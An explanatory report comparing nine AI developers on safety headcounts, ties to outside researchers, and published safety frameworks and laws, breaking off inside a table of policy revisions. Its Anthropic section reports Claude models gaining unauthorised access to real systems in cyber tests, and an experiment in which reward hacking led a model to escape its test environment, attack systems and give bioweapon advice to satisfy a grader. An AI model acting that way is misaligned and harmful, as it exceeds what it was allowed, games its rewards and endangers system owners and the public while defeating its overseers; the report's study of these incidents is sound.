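# How major AI developers compare on safety staffing, ties to outside safety researchers and published safety commitments

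## What is being compared: staff, outside ties and commitments

Companies that train large general-purpose AI models employ people to keep those models from doing harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their competitors differ in how many people they assign to this work, how they deal with outside researchers who study the same risks, and what they have promised to do if a model proves dangerous. These differences are hard to measure because companies define "safety" differently, a tie to an outside researcher can mean a job offer or a free account, and most of the promises are in documents that the companies may rewrite.

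### What counts as safety work

At least six kinds of work are called safety work. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, for instance by finding the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept and suppressing it to see what changes. Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Safeguards staff build measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. Security staff protect the company's systems, especially the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), from theft. Trust and safety staff handle abuse reports, fraud, child protection and content rules, an older kind of work that began in social media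 and search.

These categories have no fixed boundaries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines security as protection against both cyber threats and misuse. Under that definition, people who build misuse filters would count as security staff rather than safeguards staff. The report's definition of safety includes risks to mental well-being, the environment and political systems. Safety and security both fall under the wider heading "responsible AI", along with privacy, fairness and energy use, so a company that reports its responsible-AI staff may be counting privacy specialists.

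The size of a developer's safety staff depends heavily on who is counted. For example, a hypothetical developer with 1,500 employees has a safety division of 120: 15 people in alignment, 10 in interpretability, 15 in dangerous-capability testing, 25 in safeguards, 20 in security and 35 in trust and safety. Another 30 engineers on its product and research teams each spend a fifth of their time on safety. Counts of safety teams miss this embedded safety work. It can be added by headcount or in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE equals one person working full time.

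| What the count includes | Result |
|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability only | 25 |
| The above and dangerous-capability testing | 40 |
| The above and safeguards | 65 |
| The above and security | 85 |
| The above and trust and safety | 120 |
| The above and embedded work, in FTE | 126 |
| The whole division and every engineer who does some safety work | 150 |

The company could truthfully put its safety staff at under 2% of the workforce or at 10%. The more useful figure depends on the reader's concern. Someone worried about models that deceive their developers will care mostly about the 25, and someone worried about fraud or child abuse will care mostly about the 35 in trust and safety.

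Reorganisations can also make headcounts misleading. Suppose the company moves its 15 testers into the group that trains the models. Its dedicated safety staff, meaning employees whose main job is reducing the risks of the company's AI systems, have not changed, but anyone who counts the safety division will now find 105 people and may report a cut. If a company renames an existing moderation team as a safety team, the count can rise without any new hires. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish no audited count of their safety staff, so outsiders have to guess at most of these choices.

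### The researchers outside, and the forms a tie can take

Outside safety researchers work at universities, non-profits or government institutes, not for developers. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Mila in Montreal, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which works on policy. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and compares developers' safety policies. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, works on "AI control", methods for using a model safely even if it is working against its overseers. Apollo Research, in London, tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that nobody gave them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. Many people enter the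 field through MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with an experienced mentor, often from a developer.

The field is small, and people move between organisations. David Krueger, an academic at Mila, was a founding research director of the UK institute. He also sits on the panel of seven that grades developers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is a scorecard, meaning a published rating of several developers against a common list of indicators, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, issues it twice a year. "Outside" therefore describes who pays someone's salary now, and is little guide to their friendships or their next job.

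Hiring is the most common tie and the hardest to interpret. A developer that recruits heavily from MATS and the non-profits clearly has good relations with the field, but it also leaves fewer people outside the company who could criticise it. Co-authorship is easy to count because it leaves a public record, but a byline doesn't show who chose the question or who could have blocked publication. Mentoring takes a few hours of a researcher's week and can shape what a newcomer works on for years.

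Grants pay for outside work directly. API credits support it in kind by giving researchers free use of the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. The credits are worth real money to a doctoral student, but they provide only the access that any customer can buy. Deep model access goes beyond what customers get. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for developers' employees (Kodama and Chen, 2026), summarises a list of what evaluators may need from the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers. The list includes a model's activations (its internal computations), the scores it assigns to each possible next word, its written-out reasoning, and a version with minimal guardrails. Without such access, an outsider can observe that a model misbehaves but will struggle to find out why.

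In external pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model for safety before its public release. The Code recommends giving testers at least twenty business days; a tester who gets three can do little beyond running existing scripts. Some developers have also been late in providing early access they promised. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), citing Politico, reports that three of them had yet to give the UK institute that access by late April 2024. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a company to check its safety work, would go further than a tester.

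Some developers release open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download. A researcher who downloads them has much of what deep access provides, without needing a grant, a contract or any permission beyond a licence. A developer with almost no formal ties can therefore still be the subject of a great deal of outside safety research. However, researchers who rely on the public download cannot test the model before release, when their findings could still change the decision to release it.

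### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published document saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The developer sets a threshold for each capability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and tests models against it, typically during training and before and after deployment. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to protect the model's weights against more capable thieves and put stronger safeguards on the product. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that the policies it compared also include conditions for halting development and deployment if the protections are not good enough. A promise to halt under such conditions is called a pause commitment, and it is the part of a framework that could cost a company the most.

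The first frameworks appeared in September 2023. The British government had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. They would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how they chose them, and say what they would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing their models.

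The text commits companies to assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", but it sets no staffing figure or ratio and doesn't require companies to report what they assigned. All the commitments are voluntary, and a company may change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly.

By METR's count, four more companies had joined by March 2025, and twelve had published a policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) studied twelve of these policies and found the wording too vague to predict what a company would do or to establish afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

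### The legal duties

Legislators have since built on these documents. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and is in force. It applies to developers who have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including their thresholds, mitigations, use of third parties, security of model weights, internal governance and the risks of using their own models in-house. Kodama and Chen put the maximum penalty for failing to follow the framework at $1 million per violation.

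That makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but only while the promise stays in the document. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nothing in the section forbids a weaker version. A company can therefore lawfully withdraw a pause commitment by revising its framework and publishing a reason. An early draft of the bill would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

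New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to the Californian law, but with more detailed frameworks and a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act binds any company that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined and has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Code has applied to signatories since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcement a year later.

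The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute, Keith reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). It is still undecided whether a federal law will pre-empt, or displace, state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House, with framework duties close to California's and an additional yearly independent audit. One clause would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

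That clause is now in doubt. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported, but the full text has yet to appear. A Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* said that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she may go ahead without him. The Trump administration has also attacked state laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission. SB 53 still stands for now, and none of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) pointed out.

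SB 53's framework section does not require a company to disclose how many people work on safety. Internal governance is one of the ten topics a framework must address, but a developer can cover it without giving a headcount, a budget or a list of teams. The reports that must accompany new models need not include these details either, and the official digest of the whole act mentions no duty to disclose them. A developer that volunteered a staffing figure in its framework might then have to keep to it, which gives cautious developers a reason to leave it out.

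The EU Code comes closer, requiring signatories to resource their risk-management teams appropriately and give model evaluators adequate staff, computing power and engineering support. However, Kodama and Chen list no duty to publish staff numbers. RAISE's similarity to SB 53 suggests that New York doesn't require this either, and it remains unclear whether Illinois's SB 315 does. The FRONTIER Act's list of framework topics doesn't include staffing, though its licensing rules would require auditors seeking a licence to assess developers to submit the technical qualifications of the people they plan to use.

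### The nine developers

This report compares Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. These are the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, chosen because the index applies the same 37 indicators to each. Two of the indicators, technical safety research and support for outside safety research, are directly relevant here, and the institute's questionnaire to the companies has a section on safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the questionnaire. The institute relied on public material for the other four, so a thin entry for one of them doesn't necessarily mean the company did little, as it may not have disclosed its work.

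The nine also differ in ways that make them somewhat harder to compare. Five are American, three Chinese and one French, and they are subject to different laws. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are known mainly for open-weight models. All but Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the original sixteen signatories in Seoul. Z.ai still has no published framework, though it signed under its earlier name, Zhipu. Amazon and Microsoft also signed, and both build large models, but the index does not cover them, so there is less evidence for comparing them with the others.

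## How many people work on safety at each developer

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employ on safety. All four declined to give figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. It found 373 people working on safety across the four companies, out of an estimated combined workforce of more than 11,000 (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*).

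### The Glass.ai count

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who appeared to do safety-related work, according to the full column as reprinted in Mint. It counted work on aligning models with human values, security, and keeping chatbots from driving users into psychosis. The figure therefore reflects a wide definition of safety work. In the hypothetical example above, it is closer to counting the whole division of 120 than the 25 people in alignment and interpretability.

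The firm also gave the companies the benefit of the doubt by counting people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. This fits badly with Olson's description of the 373 as working full time on safety, because bug bounty participants are mostly outsiders and a fellow may leave after a few months. Olson does not say how many of the 373 belong to either group.

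She acknowledges that the count probably misses some safety staff, because public data gives only a rough approximation. People choose what to put on their LinkedIn profiles, and a crawler can't determine whether an engineer who lists only "member of technical staff" studies deception in models or makes them run faster. The count also includes some people who don't work on safety, and nobody outside the companies can say which error is larger.

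Anthropic's 119 is the only figure in the column for a single company. The other three have 254 people combined, so OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have more safety staff than Anthropic, or fewer. Readers also can't tell which company devotes the largest share of its workforce to safety, because Olson doesn't give Anthropic's total headcount.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all told her that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply their own. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. A Google DeepMind spokeswoman mentioned "an extensive team" contributing across the company. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many people it has whose main job is reducing the risks of advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

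### The answers to the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute had already asked developers a more precise question in the company survey for its 2026 index. It asked them to list the teams that focus mainly on technical safety research and to give the approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff (researchers and research engineers) in each. Companies had to count each person once, under their primary team, and separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), from forward-looking research such as interpretability. These instructions exclude lawyers, policy staff and content moderators and prevent double counting, which clears up much of what is vague in the Glass.ai figure.

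Of the five developers that returned the survey, only Z.ai gave a headcount, "10+". OpenAI named the heads of two groups and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic named four areas of work "and more", and Meta named two teams. The published answers include none from Google DeepMind on this question. The Future of Life Institute asked the same question for its July 2025 and December 2025 editions.

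| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not return the survey | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| OpenAI | "Multiple teams", no number | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | Did not return the survey | No answer to the question | No answer to the question |
| Meta | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey | Teams, no number |
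| xAI | 4 | No answer to the question | Did not return the survey |
| Z.ai | Declined as confidential | 20–30 | 10+ |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not return the survey in any of these editions that covered them.

Z.ai's two numbers cover different groups of people, so the apparent drop of half or more in about seven months could reflect a fall, a rise or no change in staff. The December figure combined the company's evaluation, safety and post-training teams (post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text). The 2026 figure covers a single "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety, and "10+" has no upper limit.

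xAI is the only American company that gave a number in any of the three editions. In July 2025 it reported three safety engineers, whose work ranged from fundamental research to jailbreak prevention, and one person in product safety. It skipped the question in December and the whole survey in 2026. A small number is easy to criticise and a list of team names is not, which may be part of the reason why the larger companies keep answering with lists. OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers barely changed between December and July, so for those two companies the survey has yielded an outline of the organisation but no measure of its size.

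### Estimates from published research

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on a forum for people in the field, covers about 70 organisations. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical total includes 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in Meta's group for superintelligence alignment and safety. The post does not list xAI.

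The post's author acknowledged that these numbers are rough. Each is "an intuitive guess" based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and the research it had produced. For the large companies, the author drew on published research agendas and papers, and counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. Publications are a poor guide to staffing at a company that keeps some of its work private. People who test models for dangerous capabilities and write internal reports are easy to miss in such a count, and a small team that publishes often can look larger than it is.

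Several readers thought the company figures were too low. One was surprised that the post counted so few researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. A third noticed that the author had raised the estimates for earlier years, and that each update seemed to have found people who had already been in the field for years. This reader inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low. The author replied that the estimates had risen partly because the new version covered more organisations and used a simpler model, which inflates the early years by assuming that each organisation had always been its present size. But the author accepted that the company figures were too low, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind had grown quickly and employees who work on safety only some of the time could add significantly to the effective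 total.

The post gives Anthropic about a third of the staff that Glass.ai found there. The two numbers are compatible because the post counts full-time technical researchers in 2025, while Glass.ai's 2026 count includes security staff, fellows and people with ambiguous titles. It is hard to rank the developers from these numbers, though. If Google DeepMind's team really did have more than 40 people, the gap between it and Anthropic's disappears.

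The post is more informative about how developers compare with everyone else. Its figures for the four companies add up to 90, or 15% of the people in technical safety. Even if that 90 were doubled and all the other figures stayed the same, the companies' share would rise to only about 26%. On this evidence, most technical safety researchers work outside the large developers. The post's figure for the UK AI Security Institute alone is 50.

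Narrow definitions of safety staff also make departures look larger. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former OpenAI researcher's claim in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) had left. If such a group had 30 members, losing half would mean 15 departures, which could end a research programme but would barely change a count as broad as Glass.ai's.

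### Job advertisements and the size of the workforce

Job postings are public and describe the work in some detail, so they could in principle fill some of these gaps. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorised the roles open at the leading developers in early March 2026 in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but they did not publish a separate figure for safety.

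Denain and Hutcheson's numbers imply a rough upper limit of 50 advertised safety research roles at OpenAI. The company had 21 open roles for its chip project, about 3% of its listings, which implies some 700 listings in all and around 50 in research. The limit assumes that every research listing was a safety job. It doesn't cover safeguards engineers or security staff, whom Denain and Hutcheson may have placed in other categories. They also warn that a listing describes a job the company wants to fill and may lead to ten hires or none.

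Their findings on sales hiring matter more here because sales staff count toward the total workforce, which is used to calculate the share working on safety. Sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic within a year, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If the companies fill those jobs, the share of employees who work on safety can fall even as their number rises. For example, if the four companies' combined workforce grew by half, to 16,500, and their safety staff grew by a quarter, to 466, the safety share would fall from 3.4% to 2.8%, even though the companies would have 93 more safety staff than Glass.ai found.

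The developers also employ different mixes of staff. Google's sales organisation sells Gemini, so Google DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own, and the same number of safety researchers would be a larger share of its workforce than of OpenAI's. xAI had 27 openings for people who prepare and label training data, work that the other developers tend to contract out. It would be fairer to compare safety staff with research and engineering staff only, but no company has published those figures either.

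### From headcounts to shares

With those reservations, the 373 people in the Glass.ai count are 3.4% of 11,000 employees. The companies say the count is too low, and if the true number is twice as high, the share is 6.8%. If only technical safety researchers are counted, the forum post's figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI add up to 85 people, or 0.8%. Adding the four people that xAI reported in 2025 leaves the share at 0.8%. The third row below is based on an illustrative assumption, not an estimate, that one in ten of the remaining 10,627 employees spends a fifth of their time on safety.

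| Who counts | People or FTE | Share of 11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the Glass.ai count | 373 | 3.4% |
| Twice the Glass.ai count | 746 | 6.8% |
| The Glass.ai count and illustrative embedded work | 586 | 5.3% |
| Technical safety researchers, from the forum post | 85 | 0.8% |
| Twice that number of technical safety researchers | 170 | 1.5% |

Counting only technical researchers cuts the share by more than three quarters, a bigger change than assuming Glass.ai missed half the safety staff. None of these estimates is close to 10%. To reach 10%, the four companies would need 1,100 people working on safety, almost three times as many as Glass.ai found with a generous counting rule.

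A low share of safety staff doesn't prove that a company achieves little on safety. Olson mentions that roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding. That work earned Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. She uses the example to show that publicity for a project can exceed the investment in it, but it also shows that a small team can achieve a lot. Some alignment research may also need few people, but the work of testing every release and watching for misuse across many products grows with the number of models and customers.

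### Dedicated and embedded staff

Anthropic told Olson that the count had missed people whose day job is safety. The company could support that claim by publishing the number of its dedicated safety staff. It also said that safety work goes on throughout its teams, which is an objection to counting safety staff at all.

That challenge has some merit. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes largely from its training, so the engineers who train it affect its safety whatever their team is called. Z.ai evidently took this view in December 2025, when it included its post-training team in its answer to the survey. A count of safety teams will make a company with a separate safety department look more serious, even if that department first sees a model when it is nearly finished. A company that seats its safety specialists among the training engineers may well get better results.

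Doubling the Glass.ai figure would take about 1,865 embedded employees if each spent a fifth of their time on safety. That is more than one in six of all the other employees, including salespeople. This is possible, but it is a strong claim for a company to make without evidence. Glass.ai may also have counted some embedded staff already, because its broad rule included people with generic technical titles.

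One argument for counting dedicated safety staff is that only they have the time and the standing to object. The claim about time is probably right. An engineer who has a launch deadline and spends one day a week on safety can most easily postpone the safety work. Working out whether a model conceals its aims can take months of concentrated effort, which five people working on it one day a week are unlikely to match. Engineers also have less incentive than testers to find serious flaws, because finding flaws is a tester's job but delays an engineer's own project.

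The claim about standing is weaker. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly over the dangers of AI, employees at several developers began to organise. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on conversations with a dozen of them, six of whom said that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. The article does not break these workers down by role, so dedicated safety staff may have led the effort. But it describes AI researchers in general at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google talking in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners, and it does not limit the protest to safety teams.

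It is unclear whether such objections change anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that same week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, but Coxon's posts had also drawn worldwide attention, so the timing doesn't show how much the objections or the attention influenced him. An employee who appeals to an executive has no formal power to hold back a release.

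Dedicated safety staff may also lack the authority to hold a model back. Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until he quit in February 2026, writing of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Olson also reports that former employees had rarely seen a company hold a model back over safety concerns. People who leave and then speak publicly are likely to be unhappier than those who stay, so their accounts may be too negative. But the Future of Life Institute pointed to a similar weakness in the companies' rules, which hiring more researchers would not change. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

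A fair count therefore includes embedded safety work, measured in FTE, but lists it separately from dedicated work. A combined total would treat hours that can be diverted to meet a deadline as equal to hours reserved for safety.

### What a developer would have to publish

The institute's survey question is close to a usable template. A developer could answer it with one dated table that gives the FTEs in each kind of safety work, from alignment to trust and safety, and counts each person once. The table would list fellows and contractors separately and leave out bug bounty participants. The developer would have to state its rule for counting embedded work, for example that it includes anyone who spends at least a day a week on safety, and explain how it knows who meets that rule. The table would also need the total workforce on the same date, divided at least into research, engineering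 and sales, so that readers could choose their own comparison.

When a company moves or renames a team, it should also recalculate the previous year's figures under the new structure. If Z.ai had done this in 2026, readers would know whether its safety staff had really shrunk.

An outside auditor could check the table against the payroll and read a sample of job descriptions without publishing anyone's name. To show how much authority safety staff have, as well as how many there are, the company would have to say who can delay a release over the product team's objections and how often they did so in the past year.

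Z.ai told the institute in July 2025 that such information was confidential, and the other companies have not explained their silence. Commercial secrecy is a weak reason, because a headcount reveals very little about how to build a model and rivals can already search LinkedIn, as Glass.ai did. OpenAI also already names its safety leaders and lists their subteams. A more plausible reason is that a company that published a figure would have to explain any later fall.

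## Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in San Francisco in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls its strategy a "Race to the Top". The plan is to build advanced AI carefully and publish its safety methods, which Anthropic expects competitors to copy because recruits and customers will ask for them. Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The strategy also depends on outsiders being able to see what Anthropic does and believe its promises.

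### The safety teams

Anthropic has four main teams for safety research and engineering. Alignment Science studies why models behave in ways their developers did not intend and how training can prevent it. The Interpretability team examines models' internal computations. The Frontier Red Team tests what advanced models could do in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology. Safeguards builds filters and monitoring for released models and works with outside experts to test the company's usage rules for weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

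The company's response to a series of incidents in 2026 illustrates this work. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and an error in an outside organisation's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the models' conduct partly to motivated reasoning. They had been told that the systems around them were simulated, and they may have explained away evidence that they had reached real ones. Researchers were using interpretability methods to find out whether the models knew the systems were real.

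Alignment researchers also tested whether faulty training could produce this kind of behaviour. They trained a model of the same class as Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, on 80 flawed tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training, and neither did several public Claude models. The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can cause such behaviour, but it doesn't show that reward hacking caused the July incidents. Anthropic suspects only a partial link.

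Some of Anthropic's safety work happens outside the four teams. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month so that staff could rebuild the system and the environments' creators could fix them. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training for longer than they should have.

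Anthropic's survey answers do not give the size of any of its teams. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which is too vague to give a headcount. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), a machine-generated summary from July, reports that the company was hiring 32 safety and security specialists. The summary is weak evidence, and the jobs it describes concern misuse, from nuclear weapons to financial fraud, so it gives little indication of how many people study alignment.

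### Staff moved from other work

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move had begun in early April, before the July disclosures. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its new Mythos models were an attractive target for well-resourced attackers and its staff were using many more autonomous agents. Product teams stopped developing most new features in the meantime.

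The effort as a whole went into measures such as cutting the number of accounts with access to model weights and blocking outbound network traffic by default, so it was not equivalent to adding 150 safety researchers. These measures protect against theft and make it harder for a model to escape, but they don't explain why a model would try. The reassignment was also temporary. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer, so a count of safety staff in September would have found few of these engineers. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, but Anthropic did not say how many.

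A second reassignment, announced on 30 November, comes closer to an expansion of safety staff. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. If all of them stayed, Anthropic's safety staff could roughly double from the outside estimate of 119. But the figure covers all four kinds of work, and without a breakdown we can't know how many of these people will do alignment research.

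Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, which Amodei said was a proactive step and not a response to an incident. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models as well. As Amodei argued, a delay of at least six weeks is a real competitive disadvantage when only a few months often separate the leading American developers, which makes it stronger evidence of the company's priorities than a statement about how much it cares.

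### Fellows, mentoring and API credits

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people from outside the company to do full-time safety research, with Anthropic staff as mentors. Anthropic planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows for early 2025, who would work for six months at $2,100 a week. For its 2026 cohorts it offered four months at $3,850 a week, plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing. The company said that more than 40% of the first cohort later joined it full time, which would be around five people if the cohort was the planned size.

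The programme therefore trains new researchers and also gives Anthropic a long look at them as possible hires. A fellow gets money, mentors and computing power that few doctoral students have, but works on questions that suit Anthropic's staff. Anthropic researchers also mentor newcomers through MATS, the training programme described earlier. They run one of its streams (a group of mentors who take on participants together) with researchers from OpenAI. Participants in that stream can build ties with both companies, so the stream is less of a recruiting channel for either one.

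The External Researcher Access Program requires less of outside safety researchers than the fellowship does, and offers them less support. It gives them free API credit, usually $1,000, which is one-fifteenth of a fellow's monthly computing budget. The credit covers a modest experiment on a finished model but not the researcher's time.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly open, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training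 of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept this commitment but gave Anthropic more discretion in applying it. The company replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In notes on its policy page, Anthropic admitted several lapses under the first version. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

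Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. It made this change in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 safeguards and so had to meet the standard.

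Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained the company's central promise, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

### Version 3 and the condition about competitors

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

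Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the promise to delay in an appendix about competitors. The promise applies in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

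Suppose that Anthropic builds a highly capable model and a rival with weak safeguards is three months behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this situation, where it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. Yet this is the kind of race in which a pause commitment would matter most. It's also realistic, given Amodei's remark about how little time separates the American developers.

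The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promise further. It covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if larger training runs and more efficient algorithms together brought a ninefold gain in a normal year, the doubled pace would be 81-fold. A model that helped amateurs make a biological weapon would not meet this definition. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones for such a model, but the appendix doesn't require a delay.

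The company has revised the policy four times since February:

| Version | Date (2026) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated research; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
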